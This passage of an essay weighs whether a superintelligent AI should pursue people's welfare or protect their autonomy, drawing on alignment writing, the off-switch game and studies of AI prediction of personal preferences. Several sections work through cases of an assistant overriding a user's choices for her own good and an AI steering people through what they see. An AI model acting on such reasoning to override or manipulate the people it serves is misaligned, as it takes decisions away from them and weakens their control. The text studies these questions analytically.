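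But this protects freedom only if the extrapolated people still want it, and want it for others. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. Instead, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only accept or reject it. The judge might reject even a good outcome, because Yudkowsky thought something about the future was bound to horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800.

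He called the essay obsolete within two days of writing it and said he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

### Rules that leave people to steer

In late 2008 and early 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on "Fun Theory", about what would make life worth living once its worst problems were solved. One of them, *Free to Optimize*, begins with the legal practice of following precedent. He had once thought judges were foolish to follow it, just as engineers would be foolish to treat their predecessors' decisions as binding. He changed his mind when he learned that precedent makes courts predictable, which lets people plan their own affairs.

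*31 Laws of Fun*, which sums up the series, applies the same idea to a world with a superintelligence. It argues that lives should not be so choreographed that people no longer need to imagine and plan their own futures. It proposes stable rules that are the same for everyone. Most of the improvement in people's lives would then come from choosing good rules at the start, and nobody would need to adjust individual lives.

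Rules of this kind could help Ana without affecting her decision. In the earlier example, retraining was worth 48 if dropping out left her at 0, and staying was worth 50, so she should have stayed. Suppose a new background rule kept anyone who failed at something from falling below 30. With her 60 per cent chance of qualifying, retraining would then be worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60, so it would no longer be a mistake.

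General rules still fit some people badly. Even if the system could predict that Ana would drop out, it would have to let her lose three years that it could have saved. *Amputation of Destiny* argues that preventing suffering can't give life lasting meaning, because the work ends when there are no more victims. That is a good reason to want a future that offers something else, but it doesn't justify delaying rescue for people who need it, which the essay also says should come as fast as possible.

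### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a different aim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a machine should try only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them mainly from what people do. In the earlier paper *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues showed mathematically why such uncertainty could lead a machine to let people switch it off.

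Suppose the assistant is considering withdrawing Ana's application. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this would make her life 20 points better and a 30 per cent chance that it would make her life 30 points worse. The expected gain from acting without asking is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 points. If the assistant asks first, and Ana knows whether withdrawing would help her, she will agree only if it would. The expected gain from asking is then 0.7 × 20 = 14 points, so it should ask.

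This depends on how well Ana judges. If she gives the right answer with probability *r* in either case, asking is worth

14*r* − 9(1 − *r*) = 23*r* − 9.

That is less than 5 if she is right less than about 61 per cent of the time, in which case the assistant would do better by acting without her. If the assistant were certain that withdrawing the application was best, it would gain nothing by asking her, however good her judgment was.

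An assistant of this kind defers to Ana because she has information that it lacks, so its deference relies on the best-judge premise. Russell could reply that people also want to run their own lives, and that a machine serving their preferences would take this into account. He worried that people would become as feeble as those in Forster's story. If Ana minded being overridden enough to lose 10 points, withdrawing her application would be worth −5 and the assistant wouldn't do it. But it would still override her to prevent a large enough mistake.

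### When effort is unnecessary

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what people would have left to do if everything went well. Machines would do every job better than people, and many other activities would also lose their practical purpose. For example, people wouldn't need to exercise if a pill could keep them just as fit. Ana's decision to retrain might then be unnecessary rather than harmful, because every patient could get better treatment from a machine.

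Bostrom thought that much could survive this. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that rule out machine help, as golfers accept that they may not carry the ball to the hole. Other people's wishes could also give them a purpose. If a patient really wanted a human physiotherapist, even much better machines could not replace Ana for that patient.

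He also supposed that technology could reshape people's minds. If a system aimed for people's desires to be satisfied, removing Ana's wish to be useful might be easier than fulfilling it. She would feel no loss afterwards, and by that measure her life might go very well. A system that aimed at autonomy would not make the change unless she asked for it, and it would need a rule for requests she made in a passing low mood.

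### The case for aiming at welfare

Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and most of them are smokers. Lung cancer is as painful for a smoker as for anyone else. We would not excuse a lifeguard for letting a swimmer drown because the swimmer had read the warning sign. Similarly, if a superintelligence could prevent all of these tobacco deaths but allowed them out of respect for people's choices, it would need a very good justification.

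Freedom to choose badly also harms some people much more than others. Those who are good at planning and resisting temptation get to run their own lives and seldom suffer for it. Most of the harm falls on people who are addicted, depressed or badly educated, and on their families. A rule that protects everyone's choices equally can therefore harm unlucky people to preserve a freedom that mostly benefits luckier ones.

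A welfare aim can also count autonomy as one of the things that make a life go well, but an autonomy aim can't take account of pain in the same way. If an illness hurt Ana badly every day but left her able to think and do whatever she chose, a system that aimed only to protect her autonomy would have no reason to cure it.

These arguments rule out autonomy as the only aim. They give less support to overriding people's choices, because nobody chose most preventable suffering. Children with malaria, or their parents, want the cure. Even many smokers would like to stop, and would accept a painless treatment if a machine offered one. Welfare and autonomy conflict when people understand the danger, have been offered effective help and still refuse it. This is a much smaller group, but some of them will die in great pain, and respecting their refusal does not reduce that pain.

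### Positive alignment

Researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere have proposed a programme that tries to serve welfare without overriding anyone. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) say that most work on aligning AI with human aims has focused on preventing harm, much as psychology once focused on mental illness. They want AI that also helps people flourish. They argue that training a system to give users what they prefer won't achieve this, because people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding.

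Laukkonen and colleagues propose "scaffolded autonomy", in which an AI acts like a good doctor or lawyer, guiding clients towards better results than they could reach alone but leaving the final choice to them. They would follow users over long periods to see whether the AI had helped them grow or made them dependent. They would count a task as a success if the user finished it and gained the skills needed to do it alone, or to supervise it like an expert. As an early sign of progress, they suggest tracking felt autonomy, competence and relatedness, although an assistant could inflate those scores.

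They see that helping people flourish could become paternalistic, so they require consent. Users may authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their own deeper goals, but nobody else should set or enforce those goals. Future training might teach models to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. This would work well for someone who had asked for help to avoid gambling, but less well for Ana, who has probably told her assistant at different times that she wants to be useful and that she never wants to worry about money again. The assistant's advice to her would depend largely on which goal it treated as deeper.

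Laukkonen and colleagues ask what an AI should do if its assessment of someone's long-term flourishing sharply conflicts with what that person wants, but they leave the question open. They do say that any attempt to define flourishing centrally "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". They would rather have many communities adapt AI to their own values, and let people switch between versions.

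Extrapolated volition was meant to find wishes that people would share, whereas this programme doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single endpoint, so it is more modest and probably easier to start. But developers still have to choose the underlying model's values before any community adapts it, and the paper accepts that nobody can do this from a neutral position. It also cites evidence that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the range of human opinion. Developers could therefore narrow people's choices without intending to.

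### The case for aiming at autonomy

Philosophers still disagree about what welfare is. If a superintelligence's makers chose the wrong theory, improving its abilities would make it better at pursuing the wrong thing. People can revise a mistaken theory, but a machine with a fixed aim might prevent them from changing that aim. If Americans in 1800 had built a machine to promote the good life as most voters then understood it, it might have preserved slavery for centuries. Leaving people to live in different ways avoids relying entirely on one theory of welfare, and it lets what Mill called "experiments of living" continue.

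This is a strong argument against committing to a detailed theory of the good, but a weaker one for autonomy, because the value of autonomy is also disputed. Almost everyone agrees that agony is bad, so someone unsure about everything else might reasonably start by preventing it. Aiming at autonomy also requires a theory of which choices matter. Some researchers have tried to avoid needing one by measuring how much power people have over what happens next, whatever they want to do with it.

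In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that choosing good institutions matters more than describing an ideal future. They defend markets and democracy even for a civilisation spread across many planets. Economists have proved that competitive markets, under certain conditions, produce an outcome in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. With suitable transfers of wealth, a market can reach any such outcome. Goldstein and Salib conclude that without market failures, such as monopoly or pollution, even a superintelligent planner could not allocate goods better, though it might do so more cheaply.

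In this theorem, being better off means getting more of what one prefers. If Ana prefers physiotherapy because she is wrong about how it will suit her, her retraining still counts as a gain under the theorem. So the theorem can't rule out that a planner would improve on her choice, which is the question here. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that they treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, and that hedonists, for example, would not.

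Goldstein and Salib's argument about correcting mistakes applies better to Ana. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Similarly, Ana doesn't need to know in advance whether she will like the work, as long as she can notice after a term that she hates it and leave. Goldstein and Salib think this advantage of democracy may grow, because the range of possible futures will be wider and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for much longer.

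They also compare liberal institutions with an attempt to reach something better by force. Suppose a small group with good values seizes power. If it succeeds, it creates a society worth 50 per cent of the best possible, but it has only a 20 per cent chance. Keeping markets and democracy is certain to achieve 45 per cent. Assuming failure is worth nothing, the seizure is worth only 0.2 × 50 = 10 per cent on average. This is a good warning to would-be benevolent dictators, but the result depends on the made-up odds. If the group had a 95 per cent chance of success, seizing power would be worth 47.5 per cent, more than keeping markets and democracy.

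Goldstein and Salib therefore defend liberty as the best route to welfare. If a superintelligence could reliably promote welfare better than free people do, their argument would favour letting it decide, but someone who thinks Ana's choices are hers by right would still object. Goldstein and Salib reply that policy can't assume a perfect AI overlord. That reply is fair as long as people are still deciding whether to build one.

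They also discuss an AI that does millions of years of moral thinking in an hour. They think it should be free to propose its conclusions and argue for them in public, but should have no special power to impose them. They doubt that its arguments would change much, because it might struggle to convince people of strange ideas. That seems too confident about a system far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion. If it could win any argument whether or not it was right, a rule against imposing its views would protect people very little.

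### Mixed aims

One compromise is to promote welfare while protecting some choices. The system would manage Ana's insurance, diet and diary however suited her best, but could only advise her about her career, relationships, beliefs and body. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) offers a formal way to describe this protection. A right is non-fungible if no gain or loss of goods could make a person indifferent to a change in it. If Ana's right to choose her career is non-fungible, a bigger pension can't compensate her for losing it.

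This compromise fails when the system influences protected choices indirectly. It would not be allowed to choose Ana's career, but it might still choose which job adverts she sees, when her manager praises her and what her sister hears about physiotherapy. Perrier's conditions for combining such rights with the best achievable welfare include a ban on manipulation, because a system that changes what people want also changes the measure of whether they are better off. But a superintelligence could predict how Ana would react to almost anything it told her, and to its silence. Somebody would have to decide which of these predictable effects count as manipulation. They would also have to list the protected choices, and might do no better than Yudkowsky expected to do with his ten rights.

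The opposite compromise is to protect autonomy except to prevent catastrophes. The system would leave people alone unless they were about to die, lose the ability to make choices or suffer something equally terrible. Ana could retrain, because three bad years and lost savings are not a catastrophe. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that it should take less agreement to stop something than to make it happen.

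It is hard to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how likely one must be before the system steps in. Suppose it steps in when a choice carries more than a 1 per cent risk of death, and a mountaineer plans twenty expeditions, each with a 0.2 per cent risk. If the system considers them one at a time, it never steps in. If it considers the whole plan, the risk is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4 per cent, and it stops the mountaineer before the first climb. The facts about the climbs don't determine which way to count. A low threshold would eventually rule out most adventurous lives, while a high one would allow a great deal of misery short of catastrophe. The system would also have to watch everyone closely enough to step in, so people would live under its power even if it rarely used it.

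A third possibility is to let people choose among different ways of living. Some communities could have an AI manage nearly everything, others could allow it only to give advice, and a few could do without it. Ana could join a place where the system assigned careers, or stay where she was and risk choosing badly herself. Laukkonen and colleagues want something like this when they say groups should be free to copy a system, change it and leave. Goldstein and Salib imagine planets that govern themselves in different ways under a few shared rules.

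Somebody still has to set those shared rules, such as what one community may do to another and what it must let its members take with them when they leave. Yudkowsky considered giving each person a say over their own future and rejected it as a starting point. He thought a collective system could later hand control to individuals, but separate individuals could never agree to redesign their system, so any mistake in its first rules would be permanent. The right to leave would also weaken over time, as it did over Ana's forty handovers.

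Children are the hardest problem for this arrangement, because they don't choose where they grow up. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a parent could buy a package of values for an AI that teaches a child at home. The parent would then be choosing which values the child is taught. A superintelligence that guaranteed everyone's right to leave would have to decide how old a child must be to leave, and how much to teach the child about other communities if the parents objected. It would need some view of what is good for children to decide either question.

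## Whether an AI could know a person's interests better

An assistant with years of Ana's records might predict that she will retrain, that she will be satisfied with her life five years later, or that retraining will be good for her. If the assistant is right about one of these predictions, it could still be wrong about the others. A supermarket can predict which customers will buy cigarettes next week without knowing whether smoking makes them happy. The Controllers in *Brave New World* could predict that their citizens would be content, but most readers doubt that those citizens lived well.

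People don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. In 2012 the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues described pairs of options to Americans, such as a well-paid job that left little time for sleep and a worse-paid one that left more, and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually matched, but some people said they would choose the option they expected to enjoy less, often for a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness or social status. An assistant that predicted these people's choices would sometimes be wrong about their happiness, and one that predicted their happiness would leave out things they cared about more.

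The best-judge premise is about what is good for a person, which is the hardest of the three to predict. But the assistant only has to predict it better than Ana does, so it matters how well people know themselves.

### How well people know themselves

In research that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert published with colleagues in 1998, junior academics expected to be much happier over the next few years if they got tenure, a permanent post, than if they didn't. Academics who had already been considered for tenure were about equally happy whether or not they got it. Wilson and Gilbert think people overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness because they focus on it and forget the rest of their lives, and because they underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news.

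Some of the error may come from how the questions were worded. Linda Levine and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that researchers had often asked people how they would feel about an event, but afterwards asked how they felt in general, which produces a milder answer. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this explanation. Also in 2012, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.3 between the feelings people predicted and those they later reported. People often misjudge how strongly they will react, but they have some idea of whether they will react more strongly than other people will.

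A stranger's experience can be a better guide to what a person will enjoy than that person's own imagination. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's errors were about half as large, yet most of the women thought the photograph and profile would have helped them more. An AI could use this method on a much larger scale. To advise someone considering a new career, it could find thousands of similar people who had retrained and ask how they felt. But their answers may be a weaker guide, because a new career differs more from person to person than a five-minute date does.

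Other people also judge some of a person's traits better than the person does. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire compared how 165 people rated themselves with how friends and strangers rated them, then tested the 165 in a laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, which others can't easily see. Their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, probably because people want to see themselves as intelligent and creative. All the raters judged visible traits such as talkativeness about equally well. If this applies to Ana, she probably knows best how much she dreads Monday mornings, but her sister may be a better judge of whether she could pass anatomy.

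None of these studies tested whether people make large decisions well. The economist Steven Levitt tried to find out by inviting people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on a website, and more than 20,000 did. Some were deciding whether to leave a job or a partner. People whose toss came up for change were more likely to make one. For important decisions, they were also happier six months later than people whose toss came up against change. Because the toss was random, the difference can't simply reflect what sort of person leaves a job. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes.

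The people in Levitt's study were undecided, so the result is weak evidence about someone with a clear preference. Many also failed to answer the later surveys, and those who regretted following a coin may have been less willing to reply. Still, if Ana were torn, the result would be some evidence against her assistant's advice to stay. It also shows that an outsider can learn something about people's decisions that those people don't know, without knowing anything about them as individuals.

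### Predicting what a person will say

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a computer's judgments of personality with those of people's friends and family. The computer used only the pages each person had liked on Facebook. Its ratings correlated 0.56 with people's scores on a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for ratings by people who knew them. It needed about ten likes to judge more accurately than a colleague and about 300 to judge more accurately than a spouse.

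The questionnaire recorded how people described themselves, so even a perfect match would only have shown that the computer could predict how they saw themselves. The researchers partly avoided this problem by also predicting other facts about people. For a few of these, including drug and alcohol use, the computer's ratings were a better guide than the person's own questionnaire, which suggests the ratings contained some useful information that the person's self-description did not.

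Researchers have since tried to build digital twins, language models that answer questions as a particular person would. The best-known attempt began with two-hour interviews of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. In the first version, the researchers gave each transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to answer survey questions as the person interviewed. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

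The 85 per cent figure is relative to how often people repeated their own answers. They changed about a fifth of them, so the simulations got fewer than 85 per cent of answers right. The same team has since repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, report that simulations based on both interviews and surveys got 72.8 per cent of answers right, while people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. On the relative measure, the simulations scored about 92 per cent. But a program that used no information about individuals and gave everyone the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, for a relative score of about 75 per cent.

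Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, covering personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job, and compared people's answers with their twins'. The average correlation was about 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical question.

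The twins' accuracy score was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The score measures how close an answer is on the scale, so an answer of 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, scored 0.746. The 0.002 difference between the two sets of twins was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why the figures disagree

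Suppose most people rate chocolate 6 out of 7 and liver 2. A program with no information about Ana could predict 6 and 2 for her and would probably be close. Its predictions would also correlate well with her ratings across a long list of foods, because they would reflect what people generally like. But if Ana loved liver, the program would be wrong about the one food where information about her would have helped. A test of personal knowledge therefore has to take one food at a time and measure how well the program distinguishes the people who love it from those who don't. The correlation of 0.20 measures this, while the high accuracy scores mostly measure knowledge of people in general.

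In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) checked how much of a twin's success came from such general knowledge. In the 500-question dataset behind the mega-study, twins using GPT-4.1-mini were 89.0 per cent as accurate at predicting people's answers as people were at repeating them. Predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6 per cent, so the twins did worse than a method that used no information about the individual.

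The twins failed to predict plenty of people's stable opinions, so their errors weren't only due to randomness in people's unusual answers, which no machine could predict. Ahn and colleagues tested how random these answers were by using questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart, and found that 61 per cent of the variation around the average answer was stable. Most of that was specific to particular questions, like a taste for jazz but not for cilantro. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58 per cent of this question-specific part, whereas the twin recovered about 10 per cent.

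| Test | Model | Score with personal data | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attitudes (Park and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% correct | 59.3% (most common answer) |
| Games with real money (Park and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average error 0.29 | Average error 0.28 (average choice) |
| Mega-study (Peng and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 0.748 accuracy | 0.734 (same model, no personal data) |
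| Reasoning and decision tasks (Ahn and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 accuracy | 75.56 (average answer) |

The first row is a real success. The simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Many of the survey's questions were about politics, religion and family, and the participants had already discussed these subjects or answered related questions. Ahn and colleagues similarly found that their twins did far better at predicting people's support for policies than at predicting their answers on other subjects.

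The second row gives more reason to doubt that a machine can predict what people will do. In the games, participants decided how much money to keep, share or entrust to someone else. Data from a two-hour interview and a long survey did not make the simulations better at predicting these choices, and the simulations' own choices were closer to a textbook profit-seeker's than the real people's were. Ana's decision to give up most of her savings may be more like the choices in these games than like answers to a survey about religion.

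Newer models have not reliably closed the gap. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested open models including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 on reasoning and decision tasks, and most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins could reproduce average results but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal data improved some aspects of performance, but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants researchers needed.

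*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well models could fill in a personality questionnaire on behalf of 125 Facebook users after reading their posts. The posts did not consistently help, and the models did worst with people whose personalities were unusual. The test is weaker evidence about current AI than its date suggests, because it used GPT-4 and three small open models, all years old, and gave them an average of under 900 words of posts per person.

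Simpler methods sometimes do better if they can learn from other people's answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model this way, and it explained 15 per cent of the variation around the average answer, compared with 5 per cent for the language model. Youyou's computer also learned from other people's answers. A company with millions of users could learn a great deal about common choices, such as which insurance to buy, but it would have far fewer examples of unusual ones, such as a 41-year-old claims handler becoming a physiotherapist.

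The models in these studies did not have years of private messages, health data and spending records, so Ana's assistant might do much better. But all the digital-twin tests count a person's own answer as correct, and better data would not change that. A perfect twin would give the same answers about Ana's interests as Ana herself, including the wrong ones.

To show that an AI knew better, researchers would need a different test. They could ask 1,000 people who were about to change jobs to predict how satisfied they would be a year later, have an AI make the same predictions, and see which were closer. If people's forecasts correlate only about 0.3 with their later feelings, as in the older studies, the AI's predictions might well be closer. That would show that the AI was better at predicting satisfaction with the jobs people took, but not whether it was better for the jobs they turned down.

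### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and has left no instructions, doctors in many countries ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies of such predictions in 2006 and found that relatives and other representatives were right about 68 per cent of the time. When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, these representatives do only slightly better than chance, according to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024).

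Wendler and the ethicist Annette Rid had earlier proposed a program that would predict a patient's wishes from those of people of a similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this treated patients as members of a group rather than as people with their own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4, which would train a language model on the patient's emails, medical records and other writing. It would also try to predict how sure patients were of their wishes and how much they wanted their families involved.

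So far, such tools do about as well as relatives. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4, after seeing some of a person's choices between treatments, predicted others with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In another experiment in the paper, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five examples to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype by other researchers that was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time. These figures come from different people answering different questions, so the tools' small lead over relatives means little.

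Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a better model would not rescue the idea:

1. Either the patient's records contain evidence of what they would want, or they don't.
2. If they do, doctors and relatives should read that evidence directly. Training a model on it hides when the patient said something, to whom, and whether they were joking.
3. If they don't, the model falls back on what people in general want, but may express it in the patient's own style, which makes a guess look like knowledge.
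4. So the model is either unnecessary or unhelpful.

Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them. The tool's results would be easier to check than a prediction. An assistant could do something similar for Ana by showing her what she wrote when she dropped her evening courses.

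The first step leaves out indirect evidence, which is common. A patient who never mentioned feeding tubes may have left hundreds of small clues in their messages to how they felt about dependence, pain and religion. No single message would settle whether they would want a feeding tube, and a family could not weigh them all in an afternoon. Park and colleagues found that participants had stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, but had given some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A model might be useful in these cases, though it would need to show which clues it had relied on. Marchegiani's third step would still apply when there were no clues.

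Researchers can't easily check any of these methods on the patients who need them. Instead, they usually ask healthy people what they would want if they had a hypothetical illness, and see whether a relative or a program can predict the answers. Doctors can ask real patients who recover what they would have wanted, but Earp and colleagues point out in their 2026 reply that the illness may have changed the patients' minds.

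Even if an AI predicted a patient's choice perfectly, that choice might not be good for the patient. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the P4 worked as well as its inventors hope, doctors and families might feel obliged to follow it, and would find it harder to act on what they thought was best for the patient. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the opposite worry, that doctors might one day overrule patients who are able to decide for themselves. Supporters of these tools say that relatives have a biased view of what patients want, and the same argument could be used against patients, who can also misjudge themselves.

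### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made by imagining the results and picking the best. Her main example is having a first child. People who have never been parents don't know what it will be like to love their own child, so they can't judge how much that experience would be worth to them. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about. Someone who values travel and quiet may value them much less two years later and be glad of the change.

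An AI could help with the first of these problems. It could use other parents' reports to predict how satisfied someone would be as a parent, without knowing what parenthood feels like. Paul thinks that people who chose on such evidence alone would be setting aside their own point of view on their lives. That is a reason for them to hesitate before deferring, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

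The change in values is harder to deal with. Suppose an assistant could predict exactly how Ana would rate each life out of 100, both now and in ten years:

| Who is judging | Staying in insurance | Becoming a physiotherapist |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 55 | 50 |
| Ana in ten years, if she stays | 70 | 40 |
| Ana in ten years, if she retrains | 35 | 75 |

Whichever life she picks, she will later be glad she picked it. The assistant knows every number in the table but still has to decide which ratings count. If only her present values matter, she should stay. If it compares how satisfied she would be in each future, she should go, because she would rate that life at 75 and staying at 70. But the same rule would favour a drug that made her love filing and rate her life at 95. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and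 future values. This is a sensible compromise, but somebody has to choose the weights, and they can't be worked out from Ana's records.

Most decisions don't change people this much. Ana already knows what it is like to help someone in pain, and a week at a clinic would teach her more. Paul's argument matters most for choices such as having children, joining a religion or taking a treatment that alters the mind. In those cases, an assistant could know far more than the person about what would happen and still not know which outcome was better for them.

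### Interests that come from choosing

Choosing something can make people like it more. In an experiment that Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2010, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too quickly to read. The screen had shown only nonsense, so their choices could not have reflected existing preferences. Afterwards they rated the destinations they had supposedly chosen more highly than before. Their ratings did not rise in this way when a computer chose for them.

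The effect was found in ratings of holidays, and nobody knows how much it matters over a career. Even if it matters a lot, an assistant could take it into account, as it could any other benefit of choosing.

The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a stronger claim, that two careers can be so different, yet so close in overall value, that neither is better and they are not equal. In such cases people can commit to one option, and the commitment gives them a reason they didn't have before. If Ana's choice is like this, there is no fact about which career is better for her until she commits to one. Before that, an assistant could predict which one she would commit to, but it could not discover which is better for her.

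Many philosophers doubt that commitment can create reasons. If it could, they object, Ana could justify a terrible career by committing to it. Chang can reply that commitment only settles choices that other reasons leave open. So an assistant that knew Ana would hate the work could still tell her that the career was a mistake. The argument counts against overruling her only when the options are close, which is also when overruling her would do the least good.

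A related complaint about the P4 doesn't depend on Chang's theory. According to an abstract for the 2025 Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law conference, autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people live with integrity by sorting through their own preferences. Ana's messages show that she wants both security and usefulness. A program can count how often she mentions each, but she may not yet have decided which she wants to live by.

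### No agreed measure of a person's good

Engineers can improve a forecasting system by comparing its predictions with what happened. To improve a system's judgments about what is good for people, they would need a record of how good people's lives had been, but each available record measures something slightly different from that. Purchases show what people chose, mood surveys show how they felt, and questions about life satisfaction show how they judged their lives on the day they answered.

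These records can support different conclusions. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues asked kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people to report their moods several times a day for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, although both groups had expected dialysis to make people much less happy. A system trained to improve mood might conclude that the patients had little to gain from a transplant. Yet patients wait years for one, partly because it can help them live longer and end their need for dialysis several days a week.

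Asking a language model what something is worth to a person doesn't solve the problem either. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models descriptions of people's tastes in flights, flats and hotels, and asked in two ways what the options were worth to those people. If a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for one hotel room and $220 for another, it should also estimate that an $80 price difference would make them indifferent between the two. The answers often disagreed, and no single set of values could explain them. People are inconsistent about money too, but an assistant that advises Ana by rating her possible careers needs consistent ratings. If it rates two careers at 50 and 80, but would have rated them at 60 and 55 had the question been worded differently, its advice depends on the wording.

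Better models may become consistent, but even a perfectly consistent model could use the wrong theory of welfare. Suppose that if Ana left insurance, she would have three miserable years, qualify, and then be exactly as cheerful as if she had stayed. A hedonist would advise her to stay, because the three bad years bring no extra pleasure later. Someone who thinks achievement is good in itself might advise her to go. They could agree on every fact about her life, including every mood she would ever have, so more data about Ana would not settle their disagreement.

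The theories do agree about many smaller things. Hardly anyone thinks it is good for Ana to sleep badly, pay too much for insurance or take a painkiller that reacts with her other medicine. An assistant could show within weeks or months that it judged these matters better than she did, and she could check most of the results herself.

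## What happens when people follow AI advice

Even if an AI judges Ana's interests well, she benefits only if she follows its advice and the advice improves her life. In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran an experiment on whether people follow AI advice and whether it makes their lives better.

### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing their problems with GPT-4o. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they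 called for concrete steps, and whether the model was given the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group talked to the model about a hobby or interest.

About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. This suggests that many people will follow a chatbot's advice, or at least say they have, whatever the subject. Giving the model access to personal data raised the figure for personal problems from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The other two settings made no reliable difference.

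People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. An AI grader rated how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each main suggestion was, and people followed the high-stakes suggestions more than 60 per cent of the time. Among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent followed the advice. People who talked about careers were somewhat less likely to follow the advice than those who talked about health (64.8 per cent against 73.0), but participants chose their own topics, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

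The advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over the hobby chat. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, about topics such as mood, sleep and social life, into a single score. People who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Personal data helped a little here too, but only enough to bring people level with the hobby group. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later.

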